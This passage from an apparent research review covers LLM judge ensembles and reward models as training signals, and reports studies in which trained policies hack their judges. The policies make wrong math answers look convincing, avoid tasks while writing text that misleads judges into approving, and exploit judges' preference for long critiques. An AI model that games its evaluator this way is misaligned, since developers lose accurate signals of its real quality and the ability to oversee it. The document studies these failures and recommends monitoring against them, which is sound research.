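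Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. The scores would be exactly the same if the padded answer really deserved 7.5 and the judges had no error in common. Finding the error requires outside evidence of quality, such as an answer key. A stronger judge is less useful for this, because its own mistakes look just like errors shared by the whole panel.

They also give a guarantee for a simple kind of optimisation called best-of-K, in which the policy writes K answers and the one with the highest average score wins. Leaving aside any constant offset in the scores for a prompt, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

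√(2v × ln K)

and the winner falls short of the best of the K answers by at most twice that amount. Here v measures the spread of the panel's average error. If the errors follow a normal distribution and each judge's error has variance σ², v is σ² divided by the effective number of votes. The table gives the limit on overstatement in units of σ.

| Panel | K = 32 | K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 2.6 | 3.7 |
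| Nine judges, ρ = 0.44 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited judges, ρ = 0.44 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Nine independent judges | 0.9 | 1.2 |

With nine correlated judges, a search through about 1,000 answers has the same limit as a search through 32 with one judge. More judges with the same correlation would add little.

The guarantee assumes that all the judges' scores are on a common scale and that extreme errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v. The policy may adapt to earlier scores only if this limit on errors still holds after every step. Training can easily break the limit because it makes highly rated mistakes more common. According to the paper, the result does not cover a policy and judges that change together.

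In small experiments, a weak model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 GSM8K test problems, and five reward models scored them. At least one solution was right for 37% of the problems, but the panel's average picked a right one for only 10%. This was about three percentage points better than the typical single judge, and averaging reduced the overstatement. None of the other ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average. A version of the guarantee that estimates its limits from real data was too loose to be useful, because it had 80 pairs of answers and would have needed roughly 100,000.

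### Ensembles of reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles as a defence against over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The researchers trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds during fine-tuning. A much larger reward model supplied the training labels, and its scores served as the measure of true quality. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

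They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n selection, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the average led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, but the other two rules never did. With PPO, those two rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

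Taking the lowest score works only if at least one judge gives a bad answer a low score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found cases where none did. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. They compared ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members all came from the same run.

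Panels worked better when their judges were pretrained separately. With the largest reward models, best-of-n selection on a summarisation task beat the starting model's summaries 90.0% of the time with separately pretrained judges, 87.3% with judges that shared their pretraining, and 85.3% with a single judge. An even larger reward model decided which summary was better.

Policies trained with reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all the reward models in an ensemble shared. When an assistant was trained to be helpful, about half its answers were lists, compared with only 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied more of the source, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy starts producing outputs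 very different from the training data, where the reward models all err in the same direction, so their agreement makes the ensemble look certain where it is least reliable.

They were less optimistic than Coste and colleagues partly because they used human preferences instead of labels from a model, and partly because they looked for specific bad habits as well as comparing scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically. As an ensemble grows, the trained policy converges to the one that best fits the members' average reward, so the policy will be biased if that average is.

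### When a few judges break down

Averaging has another weakness, which is easier to fix. If the scoring program can't read a judge's reply, it may record a zero. If four judges score an answer 4 and the fifth judge's unreadable reply is recorded as a zero, the average drops to 3.2.

*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces the average with the geometric median. When judges score several qualities at once, each judge's scores form a point, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. In the example, the geometric median stays at 4. A minority of judges can't move it arbitrarily far, however wrong their scores are, whereas a single judge can move an average that far.

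The researchers tested 13 open-weight judges on three datasets and corrupted up to half of the scores. When the corrupted scores were random combinations of the highest and lowest marks, the median of the judges' scores had an error about 19% better than the average's. With 30% of scores corrupted in this way, three judges with 38 billion parameters in total beat a single judge with 675 billion by a factor of 1.31. When the errors were ordinary random noise, the average was better than the median.

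How much this matters depends on how often judges fail without deliberate corruption. Unreadable outputs made up 0.6% of the total on one dataset and 3.4% on another, but the smallest judge failed on 33% of one group of multilingual prompts.

The method does not correct errors that most judges share. If every judge overrates an answer by one point, the geometric median and the average both rise by one point. Acharya and colleagues also derive the 1/ρ ceiling for averaging and recommend panels of about three judges.

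### Models that vote on each other's answers

A panel can also replace the single policy in majority-vote training. *Wisdom of the Crowd* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced RLCCF, a method that trains four models from different developers together. Each model writes 16 answers to a problem, and the answer with the most votes among all 64 becomes the pseudo-label. GRPO then trains each model on its own 16 answers, using the same reward as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which needs no answer key.

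Each model's votes count in proportion to how consistent its answers are. Suppose one model answers 24 in ten of its 16 attempts, so each of its votes counts for 10/16. For two other models, the most common answer is 38, which they give six and five times, so their votes count for 6/16 and 5/16. In a plain count, 38 wins by 11 to 10, but with the weights, 24 wins by 6.3 to 3.8. Weighting helps if consistent models are usually right, but it also gives more weight to a model that is consistently wrong.

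The researchers trained the models on 700 MATH problems and compared the results with those of TTRL, in which each model votes alone. The table shows average accuracy across MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | RLCCF, plain vote | RLCCF, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 40.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| InternLM3-8B | 34.5% | 39.7% | 39.5% | 39.8% |
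| GLM-4-9B | 33.0% | 37.0% | 37.4% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 24.0% | 25.1% | 25.5% |
| Majority vote of all four | 48.7% | 48.1% | 49.6% | 50.9% |

For every model except Llama, most of the improvement came from training on its own majority vote. Llama gained only 0.3 points that way, and the panel added about 1.5 points for both Llama and GLM. The panel added no more than 0.3 for Qwen and InternLM, which did slightly worse with a plain panel vote than with their own votes. The last row shows the accuracy of the models' joint vote, which fell slightly when they were trained separately but rose by 2.2 points with RLCCF.

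Yuan, Tang and colleagues explain the benefit by assuming that each policy's bias is independent and that the biases average to zero, so a large enough group would find the right answer. They consider these assumptions reasonable because the models come from different companies and were trained on different data. The models on Kohli's panel also differed in these ways, but their errors were strongly correlated.

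The paper also presents RLCCF as a remedy for collapse, but the runs were too short to show that it prevents it. They lasted about 260 steps (three passes through 700 problems in batches of eight), while in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments on harder problems, accuracy rose for at least 400 steps before collapsing. Collapse is also still possible under this reward, because four models that all learned to answer 1 to every problem would earn it in full.

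Voting together helps more clearly when the models have different strengths. In a smaller experiment, the researchers paired a Qwen maths model with a Qwen code model and trained them on 100 problems of each kind. Each model struggled outside its own field when it trained alone, while the pair kept improving and did much better across the two fields combined.

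## Judges as training rewards: how policies learn to satisfy them without improving

A policy trained on a judge's verdicts can raise its reward by solving more problems or by making its mistakes more convincing. Researchers in several 2026 studies could tell which was happening because they knew the correct answers but kept them out of the reward. Often the policy mostly learned to make its mistakes more convincing, in some cases after a period of real improvement.

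### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, using rewards from eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The smaller model was trained against seven of the judges and the larger against five, for a total of 12 pairings.

Each frozen judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but no answer key, and was prompted to assess whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No" as the judge's answer. GRPO trained the policy for 150 to 250 steps, with no KL penalty. Outside information came from the judges, from 2,000 reference solutions used to fine-tune the policies, and from a rescaling of the judges' scores that Wang fitted before training.

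Every few steps, the policy answered 200 held-out problems, always choosing the most probable token. The table shows six of the pairings. The last column covers randomly sampled answers, with each judge's threshold set to accept 80% of right answers at the start.

| Policy and judge | Held-out accuracy, start → step 150 | Held-out answers accepted, start → step 150 | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 |
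|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, OLMo-2 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
| 0.5B, Qwen2.5 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| 0.5B, Llama 3.1 8B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
| 0.5B, Qwen2.5 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| 1.5B, Qwen2.5 3B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 36% → 78% |
| 1.5B, Qwen2.5 7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it. No pairing's held-out accuracy, averaged over repeated runs, ever rose by more than four percentage points, which is about one standard error for 200 problems.

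Rad and colleagues' formula predicts improvement here. In the second row, J starts at 0.80 − 0.27 = 0.53, well above zero. By the end, the judge was the same but the answers had changed, and it accepted 86% of the wrong ones, so J could not exceed 0.14 even if it accepted every right one.

Wang also ran a control in which the answer key set the reward. The larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, so the judges caused its lack of progress in the judged runs. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, too few to distinguish from noise, so its lack of progress may be due to the short training. Short training doesn't explain its losses, however, because it was still at 32% after 150 steps with the answer key but fell to 9% and 2% with the two weakest judges.

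Accuracy on the training rollouts was more encouraging, rising in 11 of the 12 pairings. Wang checked four of these at step 50 and found that the gains were mostly sharpening. With the 3B Qwen judge, for example, the larger policy's random samples became 23 points more accurate, but its most probable answers improved by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error. The answer-key runs showed the same effect at step 50.

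### Mistakes that read like solutions

One accepted answer was to a problem asking how many pictures three children drew in total. Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge, the hardest of the eight to fool, scored this solution 0.82 out of 1.

Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted contained ordinary errors. An AI agent classified 220 of them by their first error and found 127 with a wrong plan, 54 with an arithmetic slip and 28 with a misread quantity. They were usually shorter than the wrong answers that the judges rejected, so length did not explain why they were accepted. Lyu, Zhao and Qin found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) that judges can also accept superficial text that contains no solution, but the policies in Wang's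 experiment got wrong answers accepted without it.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same thing when a model judged its own answers. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K problems, judged its answers without an answer key, and trained on DPO pairs of accepted and rejected answers. After two rounds, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. The false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91%, and J fell from 0.31 to 0.06. When the pairs were chosen using the answer key instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy did not widen.

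The policy's accuracy was this low because Zhou made it answer without reasoning first. The low accuracy allowed a larger gap between acceptance and accuracy, since that gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers. When the policy could reason and was right 84% of the time, the gap reached only about nine points.

According to Zhou, a judge shown an answer rates how plausible it looks. Telling the judge to recompute the solution barely helped, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%, even though the proposed answer was visible throughout.

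This remedy requires a judge that can solve the problems. As a judge, Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them, so its solutions were in effect an answer key. On programming problems, a 1.7B judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong did worse when it committed to a solution before judging. Zhou used a related version as the reward, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer. The false-positive rate stayed at zero, which prevented hacking, but accuracy remained roughly flat.

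### How deeply and how soon a policy fools its judge

Some of Wang's judges held up much better than others. Before training, Wang measured each judge's discrimination by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random right answer a higher score than a random wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the judges ranged from 0.68 to 0.89. The depth of hacking compares false-positive rates (FPR) late in training and at the start:

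depth = (late FPR − initial FPR) / (1 − initial FPR)

For the smaller policy and the 3B Qwen judge, this is (0.86 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27), or about 0.81. The false acceptance rate rose by about four-fifths of the most it could have risen.

Policies tended to fool the more discriminating judges less deeply, with a rank correlation between AUC and depth of −0.69 across the 12 pairings (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge was also fooled less deeply, but size alone predicted depth poorly across families. With the smaller policy, depth was 0.37 for the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 for the 8B Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7B OLMo judge.

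AUC is only a rough guide to how much a policy will fool a judge. The 8B Llama judge and the 3B Qwen judge both had an AUC of 0.84 on the smaller policy's answers, but the policy fooled the Qwen judge more (0.82 against 0.67). The true uncertainty is also wider than the interval, because the pairings share judges and policies.

It is still unclear what determines the pace of hacking. It might depend on the gap in ability between judge and policy, or on the judge alone. Wang chose two comparisons in advance to test the first idea. In one, the 0.5B policy trained against the 3B Qwen judge and the 1.5B policy against the 7B one. The smaller policy faced the larger gap, so it should have hacked more slowly if the gap set the pace, but it reached a depth of 0.3 about 2.6 times sooner. The other comparison came out the same way.

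These comparisons are evidence against the gap, but the full set of pairings is inconclusive. The start of hacking correlated at 0.15 with the gap and 0.51 with AUC, and both intervals included zero. Wang calculated the gap from the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy. With only two policies, the gap and the AUC rise and fall together for most pairings, so 12 pairings cannot separate the effects of the two. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

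The experiment also used only small models, one kind of problem and two to four runs per pairing. The judges gave their verdicts without reasoning, and a KL penalty might have slowed the policies down.

### The same pattern in a larger model

Google DeepMind researchers saw similar hacking in a much stronger model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was frozen and could reason before giving its verdict. The reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that favoured the policy.

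Training with the judge first raised the policy's accuracy by about six points, from slightly below the judge's own 67% to a peak of 72.6%. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%. Turning off the judge's reasoning weakened it, and reward hacking began sooner.

Debate was a partial remedy. The same policy also played a critic, which argued against each solution before the judge decided. If the solution earned a reward of 0.75, the critic earned 0.25. Debate raised peak accuracy to 74.7%, recovering about 45% of the gap to the answer key, and accuracy stayed high much longer.

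In debate, the critic won almost every time when its critiques had no length limit, because it exploited the judge's preference for long arguments. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

### When the reference judge is fooled too

Tasks such as creative writing have no answer key, so researchers often check a trained policy with a second, stronger judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this check can fail.

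Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored about 164,000 answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers used the scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first, having learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning. The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps, with the smaller judges' scores as rewards. Finally, the reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

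| Judge used in training | Agreement with reference judge (100 = perfect) | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Eventually fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given written criteria | 89.7 | Eventually fell |
| 4B, reasoning, without imitation | 85.1 | Eventually fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

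A judge's agreement with the reference judge before training did not predict the outcome. The 14B judge with written criteria agreed most often, but policies still learned to exploit it. The two 4B reasoning judges differed in agreement by less than one point and led to opposite results. Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually earned high rewards while its scores from the reference judge collapsed. Larger judges delayed this, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent it.

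In more than 100 outputs that the researchers read, a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge consistently avoided the task and wrote text that misled the judge into approving. This casts doubt on the apparent success of reasoning judges in the last two rows. The reference judge's prompt already contained rules against such outputs, and further changes to the prompt did not help.

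The same policy also scored 89.6% in creative writing on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of another model. That was slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and behind only OpenAI's o3 among the models listed. On the benchmark's hard prompts it scored 39.1%, while a policy trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs scored 86.2%, almost as high as o3, again by writing misleading text.

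The late gains were therefore not real improvements in quality. Scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, which suggests that the policies learned their strategy at about that point. Some of the earlier, slower gains may have been real, but only language models scored them. The training judge had been trained on the reference judge's scores and reasoning, so the two probably shared weaknesses. GPT-4.1 had no such connection to the training, but it also overrated the policies' outputs.

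### Early gains and late collapse

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found that a policy can also exploit a judge that at first helped it improve. Their method uses "meta-questions" that apply to every solution, such as "Is the answer correct?" An evaluator, which can be the policy itself or another model, reads the problem and the solution, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "Yes".

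When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on its own evaluations of its GSM8K solutions, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. Training with the answer key produced almost the same curve. A frozen copy of the model worked about as well as the live model as the judge. Some of the gain probably came from the model learning to box its answers, since only boxed answers counted. The experiments did not test a reward for format alone.

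When the researchers continued training well past this point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The written reasoning became formulaic and had little to do with the problem. Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the policy learned to produce text that most of them accepted. Rahman and colleagues saw similar collapses under voting and confidence rewards.

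### Adding a few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts then showed the evaluator the true answer on a small share of the prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when the share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%, which would be about 75 of GSM8K's training problems.

They suggest that a few known answers anchor the evaluator's judgments of correctness. The scale of the reward may also matter, although they did not test this. Suppose that without the true answer, the evaluator gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for a persuasive wrong solution and 0.90 for a plain right one. The wrong solution then earns about 0.10 more, which is ln(0.99/0.90). With the true answer, the evaluator might give the right solution 0.99 and the wrong one 0.001, so the wrong solution would earn about 6.9 less.

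| Prompts with true answers | Average advantage of persuading | Average cost of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.095 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.094 | 0.069 |
| 10% | 0.086 | 0.690 |

In this example, persuasion barely increases the expected reward when 1% of prompts have true answers, and clearly reduces it at 10%. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which would make the rare large penalty no bigger than an ordinary one. Rentschler and Roberts left that step out, so the same 1% might be less effective in a standard setup.

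Another way to use a few labels is to take the reward from the answer key on labelled problems and from a judge on unlabelled ones. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) uses this method, with Qwen3-0.6B as the policy and Qwen3.5-9B as the judge. The table gives accuracy on three years of AIME, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

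| Reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 9.2% | 16.5% | 11.5% |
| Answer key, 919 problems | 10.7% | 15.1% | 11.0% |
| Judge, about 15,000 problems | 15.5% | 18.3% | 13.0% |
| Answer key and judge | 16.7% | 20.7% | 15.2% |

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the judge alone raised accuracy on problems outside the training set, which did not happen in Wang's. Relative size does not explain the difference, because the judge was about 15 times larger than the policy both here and in Wang's pairing of a 7B judge with a 0.5B policy. Shen and colleagues' policy also wrote long reasoning and had more problems to learn from.

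On SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, a 350-million-parameter model collapsed when trained on the judge's reward alone. Adding labelled problems prevented the collapse, but the result was 41.8%, barely above the 41.4% from training on the labelled problems alone.

Labels can also support rewards based on votes. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 labelled problems, and the model averaged about 39.4% on six mathematics benchmarks. The best method without labels reached 38.3% using 45,000 problems.

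Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems with an entropy reward brought only another 0.6 points. TraPO tracked how often the policy's answers to each unlabelled problem agreed with the majority answer, and used only the unlabelled problems where this rate changed over training much as true accuracy did on the labelled ones. Selecting problems this way raised the average to 42.6%.

### What to monitor

The most direct safeguard is a set of held-out problems whose answers neither the judge nor the reward uses. Developers should compare the policy's accuracy on this set with the judge's acceptance of the same answers, since a widening gap is the clearest sign of reward hacking. They should also test the policy's most probable answers as well as random samples, because sharpening can make random samples more accurate without improving the most probable answers. Two hundred problems are enough to reveal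 a gap like the one in Wang's second row, which grew from 24 points to 66, but too few to confirm a four-point gain.

Kenton and colleagues point out that without any labels, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked.

The judge's false-positive rate needs to be measured throughout training, on the policy's latest answers. Lyu and colleagues show that it also matters how often the policy makes each kind of mistake. They added patterns that exploit known weaknesses of several judges to a policy's fine-tuning data, then multiplied the rate at which the policy produced each pattern by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, this product identified the pattern that the policy exploited first. The judge's false-positive rate alone identified it in six of them.

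Overall accuracy was even less informative. Of two related judges, policies exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one of three. No policy exploited a judge on easy problems. On a hard problem, a wrong answer that the judge accepts may be the only one of eight rollouts to earn a reward, which gives it an advantage of +2.65 under GRPO.

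People should also read a sample of the answers that the judge accepts. In Wang's second row, the judge accepted 91% of held-out answers when only 25% were right, so at least 73% of the accepted answers were wrong. Someone checking 20 accepted answers would expect to find about 15 wrong ones. An audit before training would also have found errors, since at least 42% of the accepted answers were already wrong then.

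Audits matter most where there is no answer key. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, which had none, two strong judges approved answers that people could see were useless. Audits can also uncover errors in an automatic check. In an audit of 300 accepted answers that Wang's program had marked wrong, 17 turned out to be right, 12 of them from a single pairing. Rentschler and Roberts recommend repeating such audits, by people or by a reliable checker, if their method is used where the stakes are higher.

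Each audit needs fresh examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), researchers adjusted a judge's prompt until the judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on a small set of code directories. With the same prompt, it agreed with human labels only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

A change in the judge's behaviour can be a sign that the policy is exploiting it, and detecting the change requires no labels. As Kenton and colleagues' policy learned to exploit its judge, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge was frozen.
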